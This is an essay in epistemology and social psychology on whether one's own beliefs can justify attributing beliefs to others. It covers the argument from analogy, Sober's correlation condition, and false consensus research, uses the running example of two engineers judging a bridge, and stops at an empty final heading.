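# Knowing What Another Person Believes: Inference From One's Own Beliefs and the Theory-of-Mind Standard

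## What it takes to know what someone believes

Belief attribution is the judgement that another person believes a particular thing. It is also called mindreading, though Spaulding, in *What is Mindreading?*, uses that word for attributing desires, emotions and other mental states as well. People attribute beliefs all day, mostly without noticing, based on what others do, say and write. Epistemologists, who study knowledge and its grounds, ask what could justify these judgements. Psychologists study how people make them and how often they are right.

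Suppose two engineers, Ravi and Lena, work together, and Ravi thinks a certain bridge is unsafe. He reads Lena's cautious report on it, which recommends a lower weight limit and a further inspection but never says that the bridge is unsafe. Ravi says he knows that Lena also thinks it is unsafe. In what follows, Ravi is the reader (the person who attributes a belief) and Lena is the target. Ravi may well be right. The question is whether his own belief about the bridge can help justify his claim about Lena, and how a justified attribution differs from projection, which is attributing one's own belief to a target by default, without evidence that the target shares it.

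Avramides (2013), in *Other minds, autism, and depth in human interaction*, separates a "thick" problem of other minds from a "thin" one. The thick problem, which is older and more famous, is whether other people have minds at all. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Other Minds*, it descends from Descartes' evil demon. The worry is that a demon or a mad scientist might have made everyone else an automaton that moves like a person but thinks and feels nothing. The thin problem is only that people are sometimes wrong about what someone else thinks or feels. Ravi does not doubt that Lena has a mind, so his claim raises the thin problem, which is the subject here.

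The philosopher Fred Dretske thought that people can know what others think and feel, even though they presuppose, and do not know, that other thinking beings exist. On his view, Ravi does not have to solve the thick problem first. In Dretske's example, Sally claims to see that Tom is angry, which requires that Tom would not look angry to her unless he was. Dretske thought that this holds only under certain conditions and for people who know Tom well, such as his wife. He had faces and behaviour in mind, but the same condition can be applied to a document. Ravi may not meet it, because Lena's report may well have read the same way to him even if she did not think the bridge unsafe. Careful engineers write cautious reports about sound bridges too.

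A solution to the thick problem would not help Ravi much either. Nathalie Duddington argued a century ago that people perceive other minds directly, but she still held that one can know another person while remaining largely ignorant of what goes on in that person's mind. In a passage that *Duddington and Our Awareness of Others Minds* (2025) quotes, she compares this to seeing a table without seeing its atoms. Gomes (2017), in *Perception, Evidence, and Our Expressive Knowledge of Others' Minds*, adds that worries about pretence and deception are not special to minds, since similar worries arise for perception and memory. The distinctive question is how anyone knows what another person thinks. If Ravi knows, he knows by some means, and it is fair to ask him what it is.

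### Belief and its neighbours

Mandelbaum and Ballarini (2025), in *Belief*, define belief as the attitude people have when they regard something as true. Lena can believe that the bridge is unsafe without thinking about it, even while she is asleep. Three other things are easy to confuse with her belief, and a reader who confuses them will misjudge what she believes even if he reads everything she writes.

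Belief differs from knowledge. Lena can know that the bridge is unsafe only if it is unsafe, but she can believe it either way. So if Ravi thinks that the bridge is unsafe and that Lena agrees, he can be right about her belief even if the bridge is sound. The philosopher Jennifer Nagel, whose terms Spaulding adopts, calls knowledge a factive state, one that can link a person only to truths, and belief a non-factive one. Ordinary speech can obscure the difference. Someone who says that Lena "has seen that" the bridge is unsafe is also giving his own opinion of the bridge.

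Accepting a proposition, in the sense explained in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006), means deciding to stop inquiring and act as though the matter were settled, which is different from believing it. In Michael Bratman's example, a person may believe that a ladder is stable but not accept that it is until she has checked it, because so much depends on it and checking is a good general policy. Lena may likewise believe that the bridge is sound but refuse to treat the point as settled until someone has inspected it again, in which case she would write exactly the report that Ravi has read. Someone can also accept what she does not believe, as when a scientist works with a theory that she does not think is literally true.

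The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy (2021) defines assertion as the act of claiming that something is the case. People typically assert what they believe, but only when conditions favour sincere expression. A Muscovite who believed in 1937 that Stalin's purges were wrong had strong reason not to say so. Lena's silence on whether the bridge is unsafe may likewise have more to do with her employer's lawyers than with her opinion.

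Belief also seems to come in degrees, which makes "thinks so too" vaguer than it sounds. Philosophers often put confidence on a scale from 0 to 1. If Ravi's confidence in a claim is 0.95 and Lena's is 0.6, it is unclear whether she shares his belief.

### Four inferences from one's own belief

Ravi can use his opinion of the bridge in more than one way when he reasons about Lena, and some ways are much better than others.

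The crudest argument is "I believe it, so she does." Its only premise is about Ravi and its conclusion is about Lena, so it also needs a reason to think that the two agree on matters of this sort. If Ravi has such a reason, for example because they have reported on many bridges and he remembers that they seldom differed, he is inferring from his own case, using a fact about his own mind as a premise for a conclusion about hers. If he has no such reason and just assumes that she sees what he sees, he is projecting. He might use the same words either way, so the words alone don't show which he is doing.

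The inference "I would believe it in her place, so she does" is more demanding. Ravi has to imagine himself in Lena's position and work out what he would conclude there, which philosophers and psychologists call simulation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Folk Psychology as Mental Simulation* gives the example of a chess player who imagines being her opponent, takes on the opponent's beliefs and goals, reaches a decision, and attributes that decision to the opponent. Unlike the crude inference, simulation allows for differences between the two people. It goes wrong when the person simulating relies on something the other person lacks. Suppose Ravi has seen photographs of a corroded bearing that nobody sent to Lena. If he forgets to set them aside, he will just attribute his own belief to her.

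Ravi's opinion is harder to spot in "it is plainly true and she has seen the evidence, so she believes it", because the sentence does not mention him. But the judgment that it is plainly true is his. The inference can still be a good one. Many philosophers hold that belief characteristically arises when someone attends to a visible fact in good conditions. For example, a person who looks at a red shirt in good light will typically come to believe that it is red, so "it is red and she looked" is nearly enough to show that she believes it. The fact that a bridge is unsafe is not visible in the way a shirt's colour is. Engineers conclude it from load figures, the state of the steel and a view about how much risk is tolerable, and two competent people with the same file can disagree about any of these.

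People may also be psychologically inclined to make this inference. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Theory of Mind* describes the psychologist Alan Leslie's explanation of why young children fail the false-belief test, in which they have to predict what someone with a mistaken belief will do. Leslie proposed that the mind by default attributes beliefs that match reality, and that a further process has to inhibit this default before a person can attribute a false belief. "Reality" here can only mean what the person attributing the belief takes to be real. If something like this default persists in adults, Ravi will automatically assume that Lena thinks it is unsafe, and he will need some effort to consider the alternative.

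The negative inference is "nobody could believe that, so he is not sincere". Suppose Ravi says this when the contractor who built the bridge calls it perfectly safe. Marsili, in *Lying and Insincerity*, gives the usual definition of a lie as an explicit assertion of something that the speaker believes to be false. So if Ravi means that the contractor is lying, he is attributing to him the belief that the bridge is not safe, and his only basis for doing so is that he believes it himself. The contractor may instead have misread the figures or never seen them. He may also hold the claim in some way that differs from ordinary belief. The philosopher Neil Van Leeuwen distinguishes "mundane" beliefs, which guide everyday action, from "groupish" ones, such as the belief that the Earth is flat, which work by signalling that a person belongs to a group. If Van Leeuwen is right, a contractor loyal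 to his firm might hold something like a groupish belief that the bridge is safe, and say so without lying and without believing it as Ravi understands believing.

Even if Ravi were right that the contractor is insincere, he could not infer from that what the contractor believes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief and Assertion* describes a speaker who says that a blue Lincoln Continental was parked outside Mrs Jones's house last night. The speaker believes this, but says it to make the listener infer something false.

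### True, justified and known

Suppose Lena does think the bridge is unsafe. Then Ravi's attribution is true, but it does not follow that he is justified in making it or that he knows what she believes.

Suppose Ravi reads only the title page of each of Lena's reports before announcing that she agrees with him. They have reported on twenty bridges and agreed about eleven, including this one, but Ravi has never checked how often they agree. His projection is right this time by luck, since he would have said the same if Lena had thought the bridge sound. He therefore fails a condition on knowledge that Robert Nozick proposed, called sensitivity, which requires that if the thing had been false, the person would not have believed it. A rival condition, called safety, requires that if the person were to believe the thing, it would be true. Ravi fails this too, because his habit misleads him about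 nearly half the bridges. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reliabilist Epistemology* (2008) sets out both conditions.

A justified attribution can be false. If Lena had written that the bridge was unsafe only because a client pressed her to, Ravi would have had every reason to think she believed it, but he would have been wrong. An attribution can also be justified and true without being knowledge, as some cases that Edmund Gettier published in 1963 show. In a similar case, an editor adds the sentence "I consider this bridge unsafe" to the report without telling Lena, who happens to think so. Ravi reads the sentence and draws the right conclusion on good grounds, but the sentence he relies on has no connection with her opinion.

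Some philosophers require even more for knowledge. J. L. Austin, as Gomes reads him, thought that knowledge requires proof, and that evidence which leaves room for error yields at best a justified belief. By that standard, Ravi could not know what Lena thinks from any cautious report, and he should claim only to have good reason for his belief about what she thinks.

How Ravi reached his view of Lena is a separate question from whether he is justified in it. Alvin Goldman calls these the descriptive and normative problems of other minds. A finding that everybody projects would bear on the descriptive problem. It would not make projection a good reason for anything, or show that projected attributions are mostly false. Psychology still matters to the normative problem, because whether a belief is justified depends partly on which process produced it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy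 gives the example of Arthur, who justifiably believes two things from which a third follows, but who comes to believe the third by wishful thinking. His belief is unjustified because he did not use the good grounds he had. Ravi may be in the same position. Lena's load calculations may contain enough to show what she thinks, but if he would have said the same without opening the report, his belief about her is not based on them.

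Epistemologists disagree about what makes a belief justified, and this matters for projection. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Internalist vs. Externalist Conceptions of Epistemic Justification* explains that, for internalists, a justified belief has a basis, such as evidence or good reasons, of which the person is or can become aware. On this view, Ravi would have to be able to give good reasons if asked how he can tell what Lena thinks.

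Reliabilists, following Goldman's 1979 paper, hold that a belief is justified if the process that produced it usually yields true beliefs, whether or not the person can defend it. Goldman did not specify how often the process must succeed, but it must be well over half the time, and hunches and guesswork fall short. When the process is an inference, its premises must be justified too. The reasoning "it is plainly true and she has seen the evidence" relies on a premise about the state of the bridge, so if Ravi's opinion of the bridge is a hunch, his conclusion about Lena is no better justified.

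If Ravi and Lena had instead agreed about nineteen bridges out of twenty, Ravi's habit of projecting his beliefs onto her would be right 95 per cent of the time, even though he still had not checked. A simple reliabilism seems to imply that his attribution would then be justified. An internalist would say that it was not, because Ravi has no idea that the habit is reliable. Laurence BonJour pressed this objection in 1980 with the case of Norman, a perfectly reliable clairvoyant who has no reason to think he has this power. Norman comes to believe that the President is in New York, and BonJour judged this belief unjustified despite its reliable source.

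Reliabilists have several replies. Jack Lyons, for instance, requires a belief that is not inferred to come from a system that developed through both learning and innate constraints. This excludes Norman if his power resulted from a recent accident. It less clearly excludes Ravi, since a habit of assuming agreement could well have developed that way.

Ravi could avoid most of this by looking up the record. The nineteen agreements would give him a reason he could state, and he would no longer be projecting. But it's still doubtful that he would know what Lena thinks about this bridge, because he would have said the same thing if this were the one they disagreed about.

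## The argument from analogy with one's own case

Ravi writes cautious reports himself, usually because he thinks a bridge is unsafe. If he gave this as his reason for thinking that the same belief lies behind Lena's report, he would be arguing from analogy, which means inferring that two things alike in some respects are probably alike in a further one. Philosophers have mostly used this argument for the thick problem, to show that other people have minds at all. It was the standard answer until about the middle of the twentieth century, when a series of objections turned many of them against it.

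### Mill's premises

John Stuart Mill gave the best-known version in 1865. He asked how he knew that the "walking and speaking figures" around him had sensations and thoughts. His answer, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes, pairs things he knows about himself with things he observes in others:

- Mill knows in his own case that having a body is a precondition of having feelings, and he sees that other people have bodies like his.
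- He knows by experience that his feelings cause certain acts and outward signs, and he sees other people produce the same acts and signs.

He concludes that other people have feelings too.

Mill finds that in his own case a bodily state leads to a feeling, which leads to behaviour. When he observes similar bodily states and behaviour in other people, he infers that they have the feeling too. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Solipsism and the Problem of Other Minds* counts Bertrand Russell among the argument's users and illustrates it with frustration. Someone who cannot solve a problem feels frustrated and acts accordingly. When he watches another person struggle, he sees only the problem and the behaviour, and he infers the frustration. Ravi reasons in the same way about the bridge, the report and Lena's belief.

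Mill and Russell both thought that analogy needed other support. Mill called it an inferior kind of inductive evidence, useful because it supplies a hypothesis that further observation can verify. Russell, in *Non-Demonstrative Inference*, wrote that analogy provides only part of the reason for believing in other minds, and that the rest comes from a source with wider application. He granted that it was logically possible for him to have had all the same experiences even if no other minds existed, but pointed out that much of what people accept as knowledge depends on testimony, which in turn depends on there being other minds. On that view, Ravi relies on Lena having a mind as soon as he accepts her word for anything in the report.

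### Nobody can check the conclusion

*Topics in Philosophy of Mind* (2003) summarises an example from John Wisdom. Someone sees lights behind the blinds across the street, hears cups clattering, and concludes that the neighbours are having tea. If he doubts this, he can cross the street and look, but he cannot look into the neighbours' minds in the same way.

A. J. Ayer argued that this is more than bad luck. A person misses a past event because of when he happens to live, but it is no accident that he is not someone else. Ayer said that telepathy was in this respect "no better than the telephone", because if Ravi came to have Lena's experiences, they would be his experiences, and he would still have to infer that she had them too.

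Defenders of the argument accept that its conclusion cannot be checked but deny that this weakens the argument. An older entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that scientists accept many hypotheses that they can never check directly. The obstacle is practical in their case and logical in Mill's, but it is hard to see why that difference should affect the strength of the evidence. Alec Hyslop and Frank Jackson added in 1972 that anyone who could verify the conclusion directly could also refute it directly. If the possibility of verifying counts in an argument's favour, the possibility of refuting must count against it, and the two cancel out. Gilbert Ryle demanded that an argument from analogy start from a correlation that someone has already established, but Mill has one between his own feelings and his own behaviour.

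The objection has little force against Ravi in any case. He assumes that Lena has a mind, so he can check his conclusion by asking her. She might mislead him, but asking anyone a question carries that risk.

### A sample of one

Mill draws a conclusion about everybody from evidence about one person, himself. Benham's *Analogies and Other Minds* quotes the philosopher John Dupré's objection to this. Someone who came across a radio and concluded that all hard rectangular objects emit complex noises would be mistaken, because he would have no reason to think the radio typical. Dupré argues that Mill likewise has no reason to think himself typical, and that whether he is typical is exactly what the sceptic questions.

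Ayer replied that a person has thousands of cases to go on, one for each time he has noticed his own mental states alongside his own behaviour. Hyslop and Jackson showed that this does not rescue Mill's argument, because those cases support at most the claim that many instances of human behaviour have mental states behind them. That claim could be true even if some of the human bodies Mill met had no mental states. Mill needs to conclude that every body that behaves much as his does has mental states.

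Richard Sikora drew a distinction in 1977 that is more useful to Ravi. According to the abstract on PhilArchive, someone who argues that other minds exist has a single case, the correlation of his own mind with his own body, while someone who argues only that certain sorts of experience go with another body can draw on innumerable correlations between his own experiences and behaviour. Ravi is not trying to show that Lena has a mind, so he can use every report he has written. However, those reports all come from one engineer, who may be unusual.

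Hyslop and Jackson preferred to concede that Mill has only one case and argue that one is enough. They held that more cases are needed only when one isn't enough to establish a causal link, and that a person can establish from his own case alone that his mental states cause his behaviour. Benham compares this to chemists drawing conclusions about gold in general from experiments on a single lump, which they can do because lumps of gold differ so little. On his view, the strength of an analogy depends much more on how similar the two things are in relevant respects than on the number of cases.

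It is harder to say which respects are relevant. Benham and the table he sits at are equally far from San Diego, and both have three dimensions, but nobody infers from this that the table has conscious experiences. He offers no general test of relevance, but argues that all inductive arguments need one, so the lack of it is not a special objection to the argument from analogy.

Hyslop later found a different weakness. Anyone who reasons that Lena's behaviour is like his own, so it must have the same kind of cause, assumes that like effects have like causes. That principle is false. Something purely physical might produce the behaviour that a feeling produces in Mill, just as an engineer who thinks a bridge sound may write the same cautious report as one who thinks it unsafe. Hyslop therefore argued from causes to effects instead. A person's mental states are effects of physical states of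 his body, in particular his brain. Like causes do have like effects, so other people whose brains are in similar states will have similar mental states. The argument now relies mainly on Mill's premise about bodies and much less on his premise about behaviour.

### Learning what belief is from oneself

Norman Malcolm thought that those involved in these disputes had missed the argument's worst fault, which was its assumption that "one learns from one's own case what thinking, feeling, sensation are" (1958, quoted in *Augustine on Reasoning from One's Own Case*, 1998).

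Malcolm was following Wittgenstein. Suppose someone gives the word "pain" its meaning by attending to a sensation that only he can observe. When he uses the word again, nothing distinguishes using it correctly from thinking that he has, so Wittgenstein concluded that there is no such thing as using it correctly. The person would also understand "pain" to mean "my pain", and could make no sense of anyone else having it. Saying that the other person has the same thing does not help. Wittgenstein compared this to explaining "5 o'clock on the sun" by saying that the sun has the same time as a place on Earth where clocks show five.

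If this is right, someone who starts only from her own case, as Malcolm thinks Mill does, cannot state Mill's conclusion. Malcolm and Wittgenstein thought that people learn mental words from one another. A child learns "angry" from people who shout and go red in the face, and can then apply the word to someone else without inferring anything from her own anger.

Gomes (2011), in *Is There a Problem of Other Minds?*, traces one strand of this objection to a theory of meaning. People find out about their own mental states differently from how they find out about other people's. This shows that "pain" means something different in the two cases only if a word's meaning depends on how people verify that it applies, which is controversial. Gomes thinks a better version of the problem can avoid this claim by starting from how people experience their own mental lives.

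Sober (2000), in *Evolution and the Problem of Other Minds*, gives a shorter reply. Even if a person fixes the meaning of "pain" by applying it to his own experiences up to today, this leaves open whether the word applies to anyone else. It also leaves open whether the word will apply to him tomorrow, and nobody finds the second question unintelligible.

Malcolm's objection is about where people get their concepts, and Ravi's argument does not depend on that. Ravi could have learned the word "believe" from his parents and still have noticed since then what he tends to believe when he writes cautious reports. He would also still need an inference under Malcolm's alternative, because recommending a lower weight limit is not part of thinking a bridge is unsafe in the way that shouting and a red face may be part of being angry.

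### What one's own case adds

Sober distinguishes two inferences that earlier writers treated as one. In what he calls the behaviour-to-mind problem, Ravi infers what Lena thinks from what she writes. In the self-to-other problem, Ravi also has the premise that he himself usually has a certain belief when he writes such things.

The extra premise about Ravi himself can hardly weaken the inference. If Lena's report is enough to show what she thinks, it will still be enough when Ravi also takes his own case into account. So Sober sets aside what he calls the absolute problem, whether all the evidence together justifies the attribution. He considers the incremental problem instead, whether Ravi's knowledge of himself changes what Lena's behaviour shows by itself.

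He answers that it changes nothing unless Ravi can add a background assumption. Everyone drinks water when thirsty and thinks it sensible to suppose that others do too. But a man who owns a purple bow tie should not conclude that his neighbours own one. If he walks down State Street at lunchtime because he craves spicy food, he should not assume that everyone else there wants the same thing. These inferences all have the same form, but people accept some and reject others because they already have views about which traits are widely shared.

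Sober then gives the condition that the background has to meet. Call the person reasoning Self and the person he is reasoning about Other. M is the mental state in question, and A is an alternative that would produce the same behaviour. What Self knows about himself supports attributing M to Other when

Pr(Self has M | Other has M) > Pr(Self has M | Other has A).

Self is more likely to have M if Other has M than if Other has A. So when Self finds that he has M, the probability that Other has M goes up, though not necessarily by much, and it may stay below one half.

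Sober gives no figures, but an invented example shows how much this condition can matter. Suppose half of all engineers are selective, meaning they write a cautious report only when they think a bridge is unsafe. The other half write one about every bridge. Both kinds judge one bridge in five to be unsafe. Ravi knows he is selective but does not know which kind Lena is.

Before we take Ravi into account, suppose that 100 bridges are divided equally between the two kinds of engineer. The selective ones write cautious reports on only the 10 of their 50 bridges that they think unsafe. The others write cautious reports on all 50 of theirs, though they too think only 10 unsafe. In 20 of these 60 cautious reports, the author thinks the bridge unsafe, so the probability that Lena thinks her bridge unsafe, given only her report, is one in three.

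Now suppose that Ravi and Lena's firm trains its engineers together, so that they nearly always pick up the same habit. The probability that Ravi is selective is 0.9 if Lena is and 0.1 if she is not. Since Ravi is selective, the probability that Lena is rises from 0.5 to 0.9. Out of 100 bridges, 90 go to selective engineers, who write cautious reports on 18 of them and think all 18 unsafe. The other 10 go to engineers who write cautious reports on all 10 but think only 2 unsafe. So 20 of the 28 cautious reports come from someone who thinks the bridge unsafe, and the probability that Lena thinks her bridge unsafe rises from 33 to 71 per cent.

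If instead the firm hires from everywhere and trains nobody, one engineer's habits may have no connection with another's. Ravi is then just as likely to be selective whichever kind Lena is, and the probability stays at one in three however many reports he has written. Sober makes the same point with two urns of coloured balls. If their contents are unrelated, even a thousand balls from one urn are no evidence about the other, but if they are related, a single ball may be. He concludes that the complaint about a sample of one is misplaced, because what matters is how closely Self and Other are correlated. To say that they are not correlated at all is a factual claim that needs evidence too.

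Ravi's calculation uses only a fact about how his beliefs show up in his reports, so he would get the same 71 per cent if he had no opinion of the bridge. Whether his opinion adds anything depends on a different correlation, between his opinions and Lena's.

### Common ancestors and other common causes

Sober thinks that when two minds are correlated and neither influences the other, the likely explanation is a common cause. His main example is ancestry. Suppose two animals behave alike but their remote ancestors did not behave that way. If M produces the behaviour in both animals, M may have evolved only once, in a common ancestor. If M produces it in one and A in the other, at least two changes must have occurred. Biologists reconstructing family trees generally prefer the hypothesis that requires fewer changes, which here is that both animals have M.

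Sober does not treat this preference for simplicity as an end in itself. He derives his condition from three assumptions about inheritance:

- A descendant is more likely to have a trait if its ancestor had it than if its ancestor lacked it.
- None of the probabilities is exactly 0 or 1.
- Lineages evolve independently once they have branched.

If evolution also runs at the same rate in different branches, the correlation is stronger between close relatives than between distant ones. So when another person winces and pulls a hand away from a flame, the fact that one does the same out of pain is some evidence that the other person is in pain. The evidence is weaker for a more distant species.

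This support disappears if the two behaviours evolved separately or if researchers find that different neural machinery produces them. The motives of human slave-owners, for example, provide no evidence about why some insects make slaves, because the behaviours evolved separately.

Common causes other than ancestry can also make one person's case evidence about another's. Children tend to speak Korean if their parents do, though there is no gene for speaking it. Students of the same teacher resemble one another. If influenza is spreading in only one of two towns, a person who has it has some evidence that his neighbour does too. The firm's training in the example is a common cause, like the shared teacher.

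Ravi cannot find out how strong such a cause is by examining himself. He needs at least tentative opinions about what other engineers think when they write cautious reports, and he has to get these from evidence about those engineers. Sober accepts this, because the incremental problem does not require anyone to start out ignorant of other people's minds. But Ravi's own case can then only supplement what he knows about others. Sober leaves open whether Ravi must know about the correlation to be justified or whether its existence is enough, which is again the dispute between internalists and externalists.

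### From having beliefs to having this one

Mill's conclusion answers the thick problem, but Ravi's claim about Lena raises the thin one. Similarity of constitution is strong evidence for Mill's conclusion. Lena has a human brain, learned a language as a child and trained as an engineer. She and Ravi share distant ancestors, and both inherited the capacity to have beliefs. It would be extraordinary if he had beliefs and she had none.

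But Lena can't have inherited an opinion about this bridge. Her opinion depends on what she has read and seen, much as a child inherits the capacity for language but learns Korean only if the people around her speak it. Mill's argument works best for something like pain, because nearly everyone reacts to a burn in the same way and an onlooker can see the flame. A belief about a bridge may come from months of reading that no onlooker saw.

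Ravi can test the argument on himself. Suppose that a month ago, before he saw the photographs of the corroded bearing, he thought the bridge was sound. His past self resembles him more closely in body, brain and training than anyone else does. If that similarity were enough to show a shared belief, it would show that he already thought the bridge unsafe a month ago. He did not, because he had not seen the photographs. Nobody has sent them to Lena, so her similarity to Ravi is not enough to show that she thinks the bridge unsafe.

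Hyslop's principle that like causes have like effects does not close this gap. The causes of a belief include the evidence a person has come across, and Ravi and Lena differ in that respect. To apply the principle, Ravi would have to show that Lena has the same information, or that the photographs would make no difference to her. He could learn that from her files or by asking her, but not from how similar they are.

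Ravi can therefore be confident that whoever wrote the report has beliefs about bridges. If he also knows that the firm's engineers write alike, his own habits give him some reason to think that Lena considers this bridge unsafe, but not nearly enough for him to know it. Even on the favourable figures above, someone who took every cautious report to mean that its author thought the bridge unsafe would be wrong more than a quarter of the time.

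## One's own opinion as evidence of what others think

Ravi has his own opinion of the bridge as well as a way of writing reports, but the calculation based on Sober's condition did not use that opinion. It shows what one trained engineer concluded, so it may be some evidence of what other trained engineers conclude. People reason as if it were. Krueger and Clement (1994), in *The Truly False Consensus Effect*, trace the research back to 1931, when Katz and Allport noticed that students who admitted to more cheating also expected more cheating from other students. Early researchers treated this kind of inference as irrational. Later ones argued that much of it is statistically sound, and the dispute since then has mostly been about how much.

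### The false consensus effect

Ross, Greene and House (1977) named this tendency in *The "False Consensus Effect"*. In the best known of their four studies, they asked 80 Stanford undergraduates to walk around campus for half an hour wearing a sandwich board that read either "Eat at Joe's" or "Repent". Students could refuse and still get credit for taking part. Forty-eight agreed and 32 refused, and each then estimated what percentage of their peers would agree. The average estimate was 62 per cent among those who had agreed and 33 per cent among those who had refused.

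Two of the other studies used written descriptions. In one, 320 students read a story that ended in a choice, estimated what their peers would do, and then said what they would do themselves. In the other, 104 students read about the sandwich board. The average estimates, in per cent, were:

| The choice | Estimate by those who made it | Estimate by those who did not | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Let a supermarket use one's praise in a commercial | 75.6 | 57.3 | 18.3 |
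| Write a term paper alone, not in a group | 67.4 | 45.9 | 21.5 |
| Pay a speeding fine without contesting it | 71.8 | 51.7 | 20.1 |
| Vote to cut back the space programme | 47.9 | 39.0 | 8.9 |
| Wear the sandwich board (imagined) | 61.4 | 30.4 | 31.0 |
| Wear the sandwich board (real) | 62.2 | 33.0 | 29.2 |

The effect is the gap between the two groups' estimates. Neither group has to think itself the majority, or even overestimate its own numbers. Ross and colleagues point out that a man who walks a tightrope between skyscrapers knows that few people would join him. They claim only that he finds it less odd than other people do.

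Their remaining study is closer to Ravi's case because it included beliefs. Eighty students placed themselves in one of two categories for each of 34 items and estimated how many college students belonged in each. On 32 items, students gave a higher estimate for their own category than students in the other category did, as predicted. The difference was often small, though, and everyday activities such as playing tennis showed no reliable effect. Some of the largest differences were in expectations about public events. Students who expected a woman to join the Supreme Court within a decade estimated that 63 per cent of students shared that expectation, while those who did not expect it estimated 35 per cent.

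The sandwich-board students also judged the character of one person who had agreed to wear the board and one who had refused. Students who had refused drew stronger conclusions about the person who agreed than about the one who refused. Similarly, if Ravi overestimates how many people think the bridge is unsafe, a contractor who calls it safe may seem more unusual than he is, and Ravi may be quicker to doubt the contractor's honesty.

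In 1985 Mullen and colleagues pooled 115 tests of the false consensus effect from 23 studies. According to *False Consensus Effect*, by Zubrod, Berkessel and Kolozsvári, the effect was highly significant and moderate in size, and it tended to be larger when people made few choices and gave their estimates first. One explanation of the effect is that people adjust their idea of what is normal to suit a choice they have already made. That would make the effect larger when the choice comes first, but the pooled results did not show this. Klein and colleagues repeated the research in 2018 as part of Many Labs 2, a large replication project, and FORRT's replication register lists the attempt as successful in its entry on *The "False Consensus Effect"*.

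Part of the gap may come from the wording of the questions. *Differential construal and the false consensus effect* (1990) found larger effects on questions that left people more room to interpret the options. For example, if Ravi takes "unsafe" to mean that the bridge falls short of the required margin, and Lena takes it to mean that the bridge is likely to fail, he may expect her to agree with a statement she would not make.

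### A sample of one

Ross and colleagues inferred a bias from the difference between the two groups' estimates. The estimates cannot both be right about Stanford students, but the psychologist Robyn Dawes replied that both can be reasonable because the groups have different evidence. Dawes (1999), in *A message from psychologists to economists*, compares them to two people who each draw one chip from a bag of red and blue chips in unknown proportions. Someone who draws a blue chip should expect more blue chips in the bag than someone who draws a red one. If one chip provided no evidence, neither would a second, and even a hundred thousand would provide none.

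One objection is that a person's own choice is not a random sample from the group. Dawes answers by asking why a student's own choice should tell her less about Stanford students than the previous participant's choice. She would certainly change her estimate if she learned what that participant chose.

The calculation goes as follows. Suppose Ravi has no idea what share of engineers would think the bridge unsafe, so that every share from 0 to 1 seems equally likely to him. His best estimate is then 1/2. Call the true share p. If Ravi is an ordinary member of this population, the probability that he would think the bridge unsafe is also p. When he finds that he does think so, he should therefore reweight each possible share in proportion to p. A share of 80 per cent becomes four times as likely as a share of 20 per cent, and a share of zero becomes impossible. His new estimate is the average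 of p under these weights:

∫ p · p dp / ∫ p dp = (1/3) / (1/2) = 2/3, with both integrals running from 0 to 1.

More generally, if k out of n engineers think the bridge is unsafe, the estimate is (k + 1)/(n + 2). With only Ravi's opinion, k = n = 1 and the estimate is 2/3.

Suppose Ravi has already heard from 20 engineers, 6 of whom call the bridge unsafe. Before he counts himself, the estimate is 7/22, or 0.32. His own view raises it to 8/23, or 0.35. If he had thought the bridge sound, it would have fallen to 7/23, or 0.30. His opinion now makes a difference of about 4 percentage points, down from 33 (2/3 versus 1/3) when he knew nobody else's, because the rule counts him as one engineer among 21.

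How much Ravi can learn from his own opinion also depends on how much he assumes engineers agree. Suppose he knows that they nearly always agree about a bridge, so that the share who think this one unsafe is either 90 or 10 per cent, each equally likely. If he thinks it unsafe himself, his estimate of that share rises from 50 to 82 per cent. If he knows instead that engineers are always divided, so that the share is either 60 or 40 per cent, his estimate rises only to 52 per cent. The more a file tends to lead different engineers to the same verdict, the more one engineer can infer from his own verdict about the others'.

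### When the reader comes from a different population

All of this assumes that Ravi and Lena are drawn from the same population. Before anyone learns their opinions, Ravi, Lena and the 20 engineers Ravi has heard from must all seem equally likely to think the bridge is unsafe.

This assumption fails here because Lena has not seen the photographs of the corroded bearing. Ravi's opinion is a sample of one from the engineers who have seen them, and Lena is among those who haven't. If the two groups' opinions are unrelated, the estimate for Lena's group stays at 7/22 whatever Ravi thinks. If a view is always as common in one group as it is rare in the other, Ravi's opinion is evidence against Lena's group sharing it, and if he knows nobody else's opinion, he should lower his estimate for her group from 1/2 to 1/3.

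Dawes describes a study in which Stephen Hoch asked business students to predict how consumers would answer a survey. The students' own answers were negatively related to the consumers', so the students would have predicted badly if they had assumed that consumers were like them.

Ravi also needs to have reached his opinion independently. If one of the six persuaded him, counting him as a twenty-first engineer counts that person's judgement twice.

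### Whether projecting makes people more accurate

Dawes gives a small example of how using one's own answer can make estimates of other people's answers more accurate. Three people answer yes or no to two questions. Only the second person says yes to the first question, and only the first and third say yes to the second, so the true shares of yes answers are 1/3 and 2/3. If everyone guesses that the share is 1/2 for both questions, the average squared error is 1/36, or 0.028. If each person instead guesses 5/9 where they said yes and 4/9 where they said no, the error falls to 2/81, or 0.025. The second person, who is in the minority both times, does worse than before. But people don't know in advance when they will be in the minority, and when a question has a majority answer, most people give it.

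He also describes a study that he and Matthew Mulford published in 1996, in which Oregon students guessed how most Berkeley students had answered items from a personality questionnaire. Their guesses tended to be quite accurate when they thought the majority agreed with them, but had no accuracy when they thought it didn't. Students who expected more agreement also tended to be more accurate, even after accounting for how much they actually agreed with the Berkeley students.

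Hoch (1987), in *Perceived Consensus and Predictive Accuracy*, worked out how heavily people should have relied on their own attitudes, given the other information they had. His subjects predicted the attitudes of the average married American consumer, their average graduate school peer or their own spouse. They already expected a lot of agreement, yet 65 per cent of them would have been more accurate if they had given their own attitudes more weight. Projecting too much was much more common among those predicting consumers (63 per cent) than among those predicting peers (16 per cent) or spouses (24 per cent).

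Hoch's explanation is that people had trouble identifying other useful information about the target and using it consistently. Someone who thinks he knows how his peers differ from him is often wrong, and would have done better to assume that they don't. This gives Ravi a good reason to start from his own view when he estimates what his fellow engineers think, but a much weaker one when he estimates what contractors or the public think.

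### The truly false part

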